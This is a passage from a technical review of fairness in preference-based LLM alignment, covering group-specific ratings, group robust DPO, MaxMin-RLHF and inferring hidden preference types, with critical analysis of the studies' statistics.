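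DPO's dependence on the reference model can explain that difference. Training multiplies the starting odds, and multiplying them by nine raises a stance from 50% to 90% but a rarer one only from 10% to 50%. The same preference pairs can therefore leave two models with different majority stances if the models were fine-tuned differently beforehand. The small DPO effects in Tülu and Zephyr may be due more to UltraFeedback than to DPO, and a developer whose preference pairs contain opposing responses about immigration should expect a larger shift.

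## Training the same model on different groups' ratings: a study in the United States and Germany

Bhatia and colleagues had a model write the opposing answers for their preference pairs, whereas Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used people's ratings in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They trained copies of the same models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. In further experiments, they varied the rating scale, the handling of disagreement and the training algorithm.

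The study had 1,095 participants, recruited through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers, picked at random from a pool of 1,761, for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. Ratings were on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". German participants read machine translations that a native speaker had checked.

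All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". Wizard-Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model without safety training, wrote the answers. Ali and colleagues gave it no special instruction for some answers and told it to write others as an empathetic person, with a focus on equality, as a Republican voter or as a believer in patriarchy. The findings therefore come from much rougher exchanges than most chatbot users see.

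People who rated the same answer gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases. This figure is high partly because it counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as different, and three people choosing at random from five options would differ 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is a better measure, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. For toxicity, it was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the six groups. It was 0.38 for both women and men, so a model trained on women's ratings learns from women who often disagree with each other.

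### Percentages that are changes in odds

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, meaning that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. They merged the five-point scale into disagree, neutral and agree, then fitted an ordinal regression, which estimates how much each attribute multiplies the odds of a higher rating (0.82 for men and toxicity). If 40% of women agree that an answer is toxic, the model predicts that about 35% of otherwise similar men will agree.

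The table lists every significant difference, with the same conversion from a baseline of 40%.

| Quality | Comparison | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 40% of the baseline group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men with women | 0.82 | 35% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men with women | 0.79 | 35% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives with liberals | 1.27 | 46% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives with liberals | 1.28 | 46% |
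| Emotional awareness | Black with White participants | 1.44 | 49% |
| Sensitivity | Black with White participants | 1.58 | 51% |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | 0.59 | 28% |

The abstract gives the conservatives' difference in emotional awareness as 27.9%, but that is the figure for sensitivity. The correct figure is 27.1%. Country made no significant difference to any of the five qualities, and neither politics nor ethnicity made a significant difference to toxicity. The seven results in the table come from 70 coefficients, and three or four of those would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The weakest result, for conservatives and emotional awareness ($p = 0.01$), could easily be due to chance.

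### From single ratings to preference pairs

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but participants rated answers one at a time. Ali and colleagues made each preference pair by taking the better-rated answer as preferred and the worse-rated one as rejected.

Nearly every preference pair must compare ratings from two different people. Even if every prompt had five answers in the pool, random selection would have given one person two answers to the same prompt only about 25 times in the whole study. Kirk and colleagues had cautioned that scores are hard to compare between people. Suppose a strict rater gives a mild answer 3 out of 5 for toxicity, and a lenient rater gives a cruder answer 2. The pair trains the model to prefer the cruder answer, although both raters might have considered it worse.

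A preference pair also records only which answer was rated higher. If conservatives rate every answer one step higher for emotional awareness than liberals do, the two groups produce the same pairs. The regression measures such overall shifts, so it can't explain why models trained on different groups' ratings would differ. The models would differ only if the groups ranked answers differently, or if one group's ratings clustered at the end of the scale, where ties leave fewer pairs to train on.

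### Small differences between group-trained models

Ali and colleagues trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All were "uncensored" versions, so they had plenty of room to become less toxic. GPT-4o-mini scored their answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

Averaged over the seven models, training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's ($p = 0.002$). Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives' ($p = 0.010$), and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants' ($p = 0.001$). On a yes-or-no score, a difference of 0.049 is about five more "yes" scores per hundred answers. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 from the starting models, about seven times the difference between training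 on women's ratings and training on men's.

Ali and colleagues attribute these shifts to groups judging harm and emotional quality in fundamentally different ways, but the comparison by ethnicity is weak evidence for this. Only 138 participants were Black, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and at least 60% of the answers had no rating from any of them. Ali and colleagues used the same number of ratings from White participants but don't report selecting ratings of the same answers, so the two models may have learned from largely different answers.

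Agreement across seven models doesn't remove this problem, because all seven were trained on the same two sets of ratings. If one set happened to contain more useful pairs, all seven models would show the effect. The $p$-values reflect variation between models and in their test answers, but not chance differences in who joined the study and which answers they saw. Splitting the White participants' ratings into random halves and training a model on each would show how much two models can differ by chance. If they differed by 0.04, the gap between White and Black participants' models would be weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

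### Whose standard the judge applies

These scores show that the models behaved differently, but not whether any model worked better for the people whose ratings it was trained on. GPT-4o-mini applied the same definition of toxicity to every answer, regardless of whose ratings the model had been trained on. When the model trained on conservatives' ratings scores lower for emotional awareness, conservatives may agree that its answers are worse, or they may prefer them.

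To find out, Ali and colleagues could have asked new participants from each group to compare the two models' answers. Conservatives' choices would have shown whether, by their own standard, the model trained on conservatives' ratings served them better than the one trained on liberals' ratings.

Ali and colleagues had two experts score 50 answers, and the experts' agreement with the GPT-4o-mini judge averaged 85%. With only 50 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 92%. More importantly, agreement with two experts doesn't show how closely the judge matches the men, women, liberals and conservatives whose ratings trained the models.

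A model judge's ratings can also match some groups' ratings more closely than others'. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares language models with human annotators in content moderation and finds demographic misalignment across models and tasks. In one of its comparisons, different models were closest to different groups. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with another judge might therefore change which groups' standards the scores reflect without making them neutral.

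### Finer scales and more pairs

For the second experiment, Ali and colleagues converted the five-point toxicity ratings into a three-point scale and a binary one, then trained a model on each version. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. They conclude that binary feedback wastes information that people can give.

That is plausible, but the scale also affects the number of pairs. If one answer gets "disagree" for toxicity and another gets "strongly disagree", they form a ranked pair on the five-point scale but a tie on the other two. The binary version also drops every neutral rating. The supplement gives no pair counts, so the advantage of the five-point scale could come from finer judgments or from more training data. Either way, a developer who already has five-point ratings has a reason to keep them. But nobody in the study answered on a binary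 scale, so the study didn't measure what a developer would lose by asking people a yes-or-no question.

The evidence for five points over three is also unclear. Ali and colleagues report nearly the same $p$-value for that comparison (0.0140) as for five points over two (0.0141), although the second difference is more than twice as large. They call the smaller difference marginal, so its $p$-value may be a misprint.

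### Keeping every rating

In the third experiment, Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement. The label counts in the table follow from the dataset's size and, for full consensus, from the overall rate of disagreement.

| Rule | Toxicity labels | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest step | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | 0.158 |
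| One rater's label | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Full consensus only | about 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than combining them by majority vote. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement among raters is informative and that majority voting weakens alignment by suppressing minority views.

Averaging leaves one label per answer and hides disagreement as thoroughly as majority vote does, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. This suggests a simpler explanation, that both methods succeed because they use every rating. Majority vote gives results close to picking one rater because, with about three raters and five options, there is often no majority. When two raters disagree, breaking the tie at random is the same as picking one of them. Majority vote might do much better with ten raters per answer.

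Requiring full consensus also leaves fewer training examples, as the supplement acknowledges. Only about 15% of answers had unanimous ratings, and a preference pair needs two such answers. If unanimity is independent between the two answers, about 2% of possible pairs remain. To separate the effect of consensus from that of a small dataset, Ali and colleagues would have needed to train on an equally small random sample of pairs. They matched the number of ratings when comparing demographic groups, but report no similar control for consensus.

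The outcome in this experiment is also an average toxicity score from one judge. That score can fall even if a minority's idea of toxicity has no influence on the model, so a lower score doesn't show that keeping all ratings protects minority views. Shirali and colleagues' analysis gives a reason to doubt that it does, because DPO merges conflicting anonymous labels into one ranking.

"All ratings" here means all that passed quality control. Ali and colleagues had already removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving the same rating throughout. This matters because *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that filtering for attentive users consistently improved DPO, though by varying amounts. Such filtering is compatible with keeping disagreement, provided it removes people for inattention and not for unusual views.

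### An optimiser that barely moved the models

The fourth experiment compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm whose "groups" are sets of answers to one prompt. The policy writes several answers, each answer gets a reward $r_i$, and training favours those that beat the average of their set:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

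Ali and colleagues trained with both direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on the combined ratings for toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO.

Ali and colleagues report no learning rates or values of $\beta$ for either method, so readers cannot tell whether both were tuned equally well. According to the supplement, the rewards came from human ratings, with 1.0 for an answer that a rater strongly disagreed was toxic and 0.0 for one that a rater strongly agreed was toxic. But people had rated only the stored answers, and the algorithm that uses these rewards needs them for answers that the policy has just written. The researchers mention no reward model that could supply them.

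If the study's code reused the rating stored with the prompt, every new answer to that prompt would get the same reward. Each reward would then equal the average, $\tilde r_i$ would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the ratings. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the general-knowledge scores in the supplement show that the models changed little. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the models trained with group relative policy optimisation stayed within 0.2 percentage points of their starting scores, and four of the seven scores did not change at all. DPO on the same combined ratings moved scores by up to 2.2 points. The small toxicity gain from group relative policy optimisation probably reflects training that hardly changed the models, so it is poor evidence for choosing DPO.

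In the DPO runs, training on toxicity ratings alone lowered toxicity by 0.243, and training on emotional awareness ratings alone also lowered it, by about 0.146. Training on toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, which was not significantly different from the 0.083 gain from training on emotional awareness ratings. The models may have learned much the same thing from both sets of ratings, namely to write less like the crudest answers in the pool.

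### Whether traits pass through neutral conversations

Researchers at Stanford tested whether a model can pick up a group's opinions from unrelated conversations. They took PRISM's open-topic conversations, leaving out those about values or controversies, and used about 600 preference pairs from raters in each of four countries, the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They used DPO to train a separate copy of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for each country, then compared each copy's answers to GlobalOpinionQA with those of people in all four countries.

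No model was reliably closer to opinion in its own country than to opinion in the other three on average. The American and British models were slightly closer to their own country, by 0.022 and 0.021 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The Chilean and Mexican models were further from theirs, by 0.033 and 0.016. All four confidence intervals included zero. The British model was slightly closer to Chilean opinion than the Chilean model was.

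The American and British models also differed little in style. Three of 22 features, including the use of colons and question marks, differed reliably between them, compared with about one expected by chance. A classifier distinguished the two models' texts with 53% accuracy, with a spread of about ten percentage points between test runs.

This is weak evidence that such transfer never happens, because the model was tiny and there were few pairs from each country. All four models were also closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests that earlier training affected the models' leanings more than the raters' preferences did.

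An experiment can avoid that last problem by starting from a model with no bias on the trait being studied. *BA-DPO* (2026) uses answers signed with names that suggest a gender or race, and a reference model that signs with each set of names equally often. Any bias in the trained policy must then come from the preference pairs. The paper proposes adding an estimate of the annotators' bias to DPO, either as one value per attribute for all annotators or as a shared average plus a deviation for each annotator. The second version requires a record of which annotator made each choice.

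## Protecting the worst-served group when groups are known

Ali and colleagues gave each group its own copy of the model, so each copy learned from only part of the data. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead trained one policy on every group's data and shifted the training toward whichever group the policy fit worst. Their method, group robust DPO, requires a group label on every preference pair. The paper calls the approach group robust preference optimisation, which has the same initials as the unrelated group relative policy optimisation.

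### One loss per group

Ramesh and colleagues first add the group to the prompt, as an index or a short description. If $x$ is a question and $g$ is Japan, the policy receives the combined prompt $x_g$. It can then answer the same question differently for different groups, which ordinary DPO can't do because its input doesn't include the group.

They then compute the DPO loss separately on each group's pairs, $\mathcal{D}_g$, and minimise the largest of these losses:

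$$\min_\pi\,\max_{g}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g) \;=\; \min_\pi\,\max_{\alpha}\,\sum_{g}\alpha_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

Here the $\alpha_g$ are nonnegative group weights that sum to one. The two sides are equal because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The right-hand side is easier to train on, since the weights can shift gradually instead of jumping from one group to another.

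Training alternates between updating the group weights and updating the policy. In a simplified version, each step multiplies every group's weight by $\exp(\eta \times \text{loss})$, where $\eta$ is a step size and the loss is that group's own, and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then updates the policy with an ordinary DPO step, except that each group's gradient is multiplied by its new weight.

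Suppose two equally large groups have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, each group starts with a weight of 0.5, and the step size is 0.5. The multipliers are $e^{0.2} = 1.22$ and $e^{0.45} = 1.57$, so the new weights are about 0.44 and 0.56. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the second group's weight would reach 0.92. If training then made the two losses equal, the weights would stop changing but would not return to 0.5, because they depend on each group's total loss since the start.

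The full algorithm draws one pair at a time and updates only the weight of the group that pair came from. It draws pairs from larger groups more often, so it multiplies the loss and the gradient by $N/N_g$, the size of the whole dataset divided by the size of the group, to compensate. In their conference slides, Ramesh and colleagues describe the method as carefully weighted DPO or IPO, with no new loss needed.

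A developer could instead weight each pair by the inverse of its group's size. This stops a large group from dominating, but it can't help in the example above because the groups are equally large, so both weights stay at 0.5 however far the second group falls behind.

### The convergence guarantee

Ramesh and colleagues prove that averaging the policy's parameters over all $T$ steps of the algorithm brings the expected worst-group loss within order $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the lowest achievable. Halving the bound on this gap takes four times as many steps.

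The proof assumes that the loss is convex and bounded with a limited slope, and that the parameters stay within a bounded convex set. The DPO loss meets these conditions when the policy is log-linear, as when developers train only the last layer of a language model. They usually train more than the last layer, which makes the loss non-convex.

Small groups make the guarantee weaker. The bound is proportional to $\sqrt{N/\min_g N_g}$, so if the smaller of two groups supplies 1% of the pairs instead of half, reaching the same bound takes 50 times as many steps. Drawing every group equally often would replace that ratio with the number of groups, but Ramesh and colleagues preferred to draw groups in proportion to their size because this was numerically more stable. The guarantee also applies only to the training pairs. If a group has few pairs, a policy trained with a large weight on them may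 fit them closely and still do badly on new ones.

### Tests on two invented groups

Ramesh and colleagues began with a small simulation in which two groups with different reward functions chose between eight possible answers. The training data were 300 comparisons, and the policy was log-linear, as the proof requires. They created three kinds of inequality:

| Scenario | Group sizes | Difficulty | Result |
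|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% and 80% | Same | Group robust training slightly better than weighting by size |
| 2 | Equal | One group harder | Group robust training better; weighting by size has no effect |
| 3 | 20% and 80% | One group harder | Group robust training clearly better than both alternatives |

The experiment made one group harder to learn by having it compare answers that were close together, while the other group compared answers that were far apart. The results are averages over 20 runs, and "better" means a lower loss for the worst group on new comparisons.

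Ramesh and colleagues also measured reward error, the true reward a group loses if it receives the policy's top-ranked answer instead of the best answer for that group. Group robust DPO generally lowered this error for the worst group, but the IPO version was less reliable. When they changed how the simulation described answers, the IPO version had a lower worst-group loss than plain IPO in scenarios 2 and 3 but a larger reward error, so a developer who tracked only the loss would have chosen the policy with worse answers. They attribute the larger error to overfitting.

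### Five countries

To test on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, on GlobalOpinionQA, the survey collection used in Ryan and colleagues' audit. They took questions from Nigeria (572), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712), and used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Each prompt named the country and listed the options, and the model answered with a letter. In each preference pair, the preferred answer was the country's most popular option and the rejected answer was another option picked at random.

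Averaged over five runs, the group robust version of IPO had a lower loss for the worst-served country than plain IPO and ranked more of that country's pairs correctly. It also narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. In the plots, both methods' accuracy for the worst-served country lies between 65% and 80%, so the gain is under 15 points. The test sets were small, with about 57 questions for Nigeria and 31 for China. At that size, chance alone can move one country's accuracy by 12 to 15 points either way, although comparing both methods on the same questions reduces the effect of chance.

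After tuning each method, Ramesh and colleagues also used a learning rate twice as high for the group robust version. With their $\beta$ of 0.01, IPO trains the policy to raise every preference margin by 50, so an untrained policy has a loss of 2,500 for each country. Both methods were still far from that target at the end of training, with worst-country losses above 1,400, so the higher learning rate may explain part of the improvement.

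Two countries, which the paper calls groups 2 and 5, had the highest losses, and the algorithm raised their weights. Both were already behind before preference training began. Supervised fine-tuning had converged without any gap between groups, so Ramesh and colleagues infer that the original Gemma model was weak on these countries' questions. But the countries had answered different sets of questions, so some may have had harder ones. A country's most popular option is also harder to predict when its lead over the others is small.

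If the group numbers follow the order of the paper's country list, groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data of the five, so weighting by the inverse of group size would have reduced the influence of each Japanese pair. China, with the least data, would be one of the countries that did well.

Because the prompt includes the country, somebody has to supply it when the model is in use. The test therefore measures how well Gemma reports a named country's majority opinion, not how well it serves a Japanese user who never mentions Japan.

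It also leaves out minorities within each country, since the preferred answer is always the most popular option. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) tests group distributional preference optimisation, which tries to match the spread of opinion within a group. On questions answered by Americans, DPO left a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model further from the real spread (0.352, where 0 is a perfect match) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.122), and the new method came closest (0.068). The three methods ranked in the same order for Pakistan. Minimising the worst country's loss would not correct this, because DPO moved away from the real spread within each country.

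*TPO* (2026), a later extension of DPO, also points out that group robust training changes how much each group counts but treats each group's own data as fixed, so it doesn't prepare the policy for a group that starts asking about other subjects or changes its preferences.

### When protecting one group costs the others

If the policy is given each prompt's group and is flexible enough, it can fit all groups at once, because each group's prompts are separate inputs. Ramesh and colleagues prove the related result that the usual DPO solution is still optimal if the KL-penalised reward objective maximises the worst group's score instead of the average. In a real model, though, the groups share parameters and training time, so extra weight for one group can still make the policy worse for another.

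Without the group in the prompt, the conflict is direct. Suppose that two equally large groups compare the same two answers, A and B, and a share $p_g$ of group $g$ prefers A. If $h$ is the implicit reward of A minus that of B, the group's average DPO loss is

$$\ln(1+e^h) - p_g\,h$$

If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second prefer A, ordinary DPO fits the overall share of 65%, which gives losses of 0.49 and 0.80. The larger of the two losses reaches its minimum at $h = 0$, where both are 0.69. Training starts at $h = 0$, so protecting the second group in this way means the policy learns nothing from this pair.

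If 70% of the second group prefer A, most people in both groups prefer A, so the policy learns to prefer it. The policy fits the second group's 70%, which is a weaker preference for A than the first group's choices would justify.

The formula also shows why loss can be a poor measure of which group is worst served. A group that splits evenly on every pair has a loss of at least 0.69 under any policy. An untrained policy has a loss of 0.69 for every group, so it already achieves the lowest possible worst-group loss, even if the group is added to the prompt. In practice the policy would learn something from the other groups before their weights shrank, but most of the weight would end up on a group that training can't help.

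Some real groups are more divided than others, and the objective counts disagreement within a group as poor service. A developer could avoid this by comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss that a policy trained only for that group could reach. Brodkey and colleagues' distortion measure makes a similar comparison.

To limit the cost to other groups, Ramesh and colleagues propose a mixed objective:

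$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g) \;+\; \chi\,\max_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi,\mathcal{D}_g)$$

The developer fixes the weights $\mu_g$ in advance and chooses $\chi$ between 0 and 1. At $\chi = 0$, training minimises a weighted average of the group losses, and at $\chi = 1$ only the worst group's loss counts. In between, each group's effective weight is $(1-\chi)\mu_g + \chi\alpha_g$. With two groups, equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi = 0.5, each group's weight is at least 0.25, so the group that is doing better still influences training.

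Ramesh and colleagues tried six values of $\chi$ with the IPO version in the third simulated scenario. As $\chi$ rose from 0 to 1, the worst group's loss fell and the average loss rose. The worst group's loss differed by less than 4 between settings, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 25. They didn't repeat the comparison on Gemma, and they leave open how to choose $\chi$. They say that group robust training has no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

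Group robust DPO adapts group distributionally robust optimisation, which researchers had earlier applied to image recognition. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes that method as greatly improving worst-group accuracy while slightly lowering average accuracy. This may not carry over to preferences, because two groups can want opposite answers from the same policy, and it can't satisfy both. Image recognition doesn't have this conflict, since the correct label for one group's pictures doesn't make another group's labels wrong.

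### Separate reward models in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, protect the worst-off group within ordinary RLHF. They train a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and look for one policy that maximises the lowest average reward:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and uses PPO to raise that average. The policy doesn't see the user's group, so everyone gets the same distribution of answers to a given prompt.

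Chakraborty and colleagues infer people's groups from their choices, so they need to know only who made each choice and how many groups to look for. They assign each person to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrain each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeat. In their tests with two groups, this sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

They motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result. For a group that makes up a share $\eta_u$ of the population, they compare the best policy for that group with the policy from single-reward RLHF. Measured by the group's own objective, the shortfall is at least

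$$c\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{\beta^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how far the group's preferences stand apart from other people's and $c$ collects constants of the model. The bound is higher for small groups, although the effect of size is modest: a group with 10% of the population has a bound 1.8 times that of a group with half. But no single policy can be ideal for groups that want different things, and MaxMin-RLHF also trains a single policy. It can share the shortfall differently but can't remove it.

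Chakraborty and colleagues' larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. They first trained a single reward model on preferences from two groups, varying the groups' proportions. With equal numbers, the model correctly predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the model's accuracy rose to 71.6% for the first group but fell to 42.0% for the second. An average weighted by group size would hide this drop, because it would move only from 68.6% to 68.9%. The researchers weight the groups equally, so their average falls from 68.6% to 56.8%.

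They then trained policies for three pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with those of the original Tülu model, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives win rates in per cent. Where the two groups differ in size, group A is the larger.

| Method (ratio of A to B) | Pair 1, A / B | Pair 2, A / B | Pair 3, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
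| Single reward (1:1) | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward (2:1) | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward (6:1) | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward (10:1) | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

At ten to one, the single reward model left the minority's win rate below 50% in all three pairs, meaning that GPT-4 judged the trained model worse for them than the original. MaxMin-RLHF kept every group above 54%, but Chakraborty and colleagues describe training its two reward models on evenly divided users, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row. MaxMin-RLHF beats that row by 2 to 8 points for group B and by 1 to 2 points for group A. With 50 test prompts, chance can move a win rate by about 14 points either way, so the individual gaps are unreliable. The decline in the minority's results is better supported because it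 appears in all three pairs.

On these figures, protecting the minority barely hurt the majority. The best single-reward result for group A is never more than about a point above MaxMin-RLHF's. An earlier experiment with GPT-2 shows why this can happen. 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and hardly cared about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. Training with a single reward produced long, positive reviews. MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones, which suited both groups. If the minority had wanted negative reviews, the two groups' preferences would have conflicted directly.

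The method takes more work than group robust DPO. *MPO* (2025) notes that training several reward models and running reinforcement learning is resource-intensive, and that training is unstable when objectives compete. DPO was designed to avoid these problems.

### Whether anyone can tell who is worst off

Shirali and colleagues directly challenge MaxMin-RLHF. They chose the average because preference data can't determine the constant in each user type's rewards. In Proposition 3.1, they require a combined score to rank answers in the same order under every set of rewards that fits people's choices. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement, which rules out both max-min and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's utilities.

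An invented example shows how max-min fails the test. In the second pair of rows, type B's rewards are all higher by 5.

| | Type A's reward | Type B's reward | Lower of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Answer 1, B raised by 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Answer 2, B raised by 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |

Type B prefers answer 2 to answer 1 in 73% of comparisons under both sets of rewards, so a developer could not determine which set is right from preference data, however much they collected. Max-min picks answer 2 with the first set and answer 1 with the second. The average favours answer 1 by half a point with both sets.

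MaxMin-RLHF is vulnerable to this problem because it learns its reward models from comparisons, and the published algorithm compares their average scores directly. The group it treats as worst off may therefore depend partly on the arbitrary constant in each model's scores.

One way to avoid this problem is to score each group by how much its reward has risen since the start of training, which cancels the constant. The proposition does not cover such a score, because it depends on the rewards of the reference model's answers as well as those of the answer being scored. But this score changes which group is protected. A group that was already happy with the starting model has little left to gain, so it could count as worse off than a badly served group that had gained slightly more.

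The proposition doesn't apply to group robust DPO either, because its loss contains only differences between two rewards for the same group, so the constants cancel. The data determine which group has the highest loss, but a high loss means that the policy predicts that group's choices badly. Preference data alone can't establish whether the group is badly off.

The case for max-min is moral. Chakraborty and colleagues take it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should maximise the utility of whoever has least. Under an average, a large majority's small gains can outweigh a minority's heavy loss. If 90% of users gain 1 and 10% lose 5, the average rises by 0.4. Max-min would reject that change if the minority were already worst off. It would also reject a large gain for 99% of users if the worst-off 1% lost anything. Because max-min ignores group size, the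 result can depend on how the developer defines the groups.

Shirali and colleagues answer that weighting people unequally needs strong justification and is rare in practice. But their proposition permits it, so a developer could decide in advance to count a neglected group's rewards three times. Max-min training is similar. Under the convexity conditions in Ramesh and colleagues' analysis, the policy with the lowest worst-group loss also minimises a weighted average of the group losses, with weights determined during training. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to fix the weights in advance or let training determine them. Fixed weights are easier to defend, because the developer has to state them and users can object. Max-min weights adjust to groups that nobody expected to fall behind, but they can also reflect disagreement within a group or an arbitrary constant in a reward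 model.

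## Protecting groups that the data do not label

Group robust DPO needs a group label on every preference pair, and most preference datasets have none. Where labels exist, they do not always match how people's judgments differ. In Ali and colleagues' study, people of the same gender, political leaning or ethnicity often disagreed about which answers were toxic.

Two approaches work without group labels. One infers hidden types of people from their choices. The other trains the policy for every mix of preferences close to the one in the training data, in case its users differ from the people who supplied the data. MixDPO, from Imai and colleagues, also needs no group labels, but it assumes that everyone agrees on which answer is better.

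### Why pairs can hide opposed types

Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The two halves disagree on every pair, so all three comparisons split 50/50, just as they would if everyone were indifferent, and DPO learns nothing from them. But if each person picks a favourite from all three, A and C each get half the votes and B gets none, whereas indifferent people would pick each answer a third of the time.

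Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a version of this for people who choose noisily. They assume that a person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style. Let $b$ be a person's weights and $d$ the difference in features between two answers. If half the population has weights $b$ and the other half $-b$, the share choosing the first answer is

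$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(b\cdot d)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-b\cdot d)=\tfrac12$$

for every possible pair. A choice among three still separates this population from an indifferent one. If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for one half and the reverse for the other, B is the favourite of only 12% of people.

The problem is specific to opposite tastes. People with exactly opposite tastes cancel out because $\sigma(z)-\tfrac12$ changes sign with $z$, so pairs can show at most how many more people hold one set of tastes than hold its exact opposite. Other populations are easier to tell apart if the linear assumption is true. The uniform and divided populations in the earlier example both chose A 70% of the time, but on a pair whose features differ by twice as much, 84% of the uniform population would choose the first answer, compared with 78% of the divided one. Shirali and colleagues prove, without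 any assumption about features, that anonymous pairs can't reveal average reward.

For three or more options, Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 economics theorem by Fox and colleagues. It shows that, given unlimited people and a single choice from each, only one distribution of weights fits the data. The theorem requires that extreme weights are rare enough, the features vary freely in every direction, and the answers a person sees don't depend on that person's tastes. PRISM does not meet the last condition because participants wrote their own prompts. Community Alignment comes closer to meeting it because the researchers set some of its prompts.

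A developer who splits such choices into ordinary pairs loses this advantage and can also give the model misleading training data. In the example with three answers, each person's favourite would be the preferred answer in two pairs. B would then lose every pair it appeared in, although everyone ranks it second.

Three options aren't always enough, either. *MoPLEx* (2026) shows that with $k$ types and rankings of $m$ answers, two different mixtures of types can produce exactly the same rankings whenever $m \le 2k-1$, so two types need rankings of at least four answers, and four types need at least eight. For example, suppose half the population loves A, the other half loves C, and each half is indifferent between its other two answers. The favourites are half A and half C, as in the first example, so the two populations can be told apart only by a different question, such as a choice between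 A and B alone. Here 75% would choose A, compared with 50% in the first example.

The economics theorem avoids the problem by assuming that people face many different sets of answers whose features the developer knows, but nobody has a complete list of the features that matter in a chatbot's answers. Asking people to choose among three answers is still good practice, but it doesn't guarantee that a developer can recover every hidden type.

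### Training one policy per hidden type

EM-DPO, a method by Chidambaram and colleagues, adapts expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for sorting data into hidden clusters. It starts with $K$ copies of the fine-tuned model, one for each assumed type, and alternates between two steps.

The first step estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type. For annotator $i$ and type $k$, this probability is

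$$\gamma_{i,k}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j)}$$

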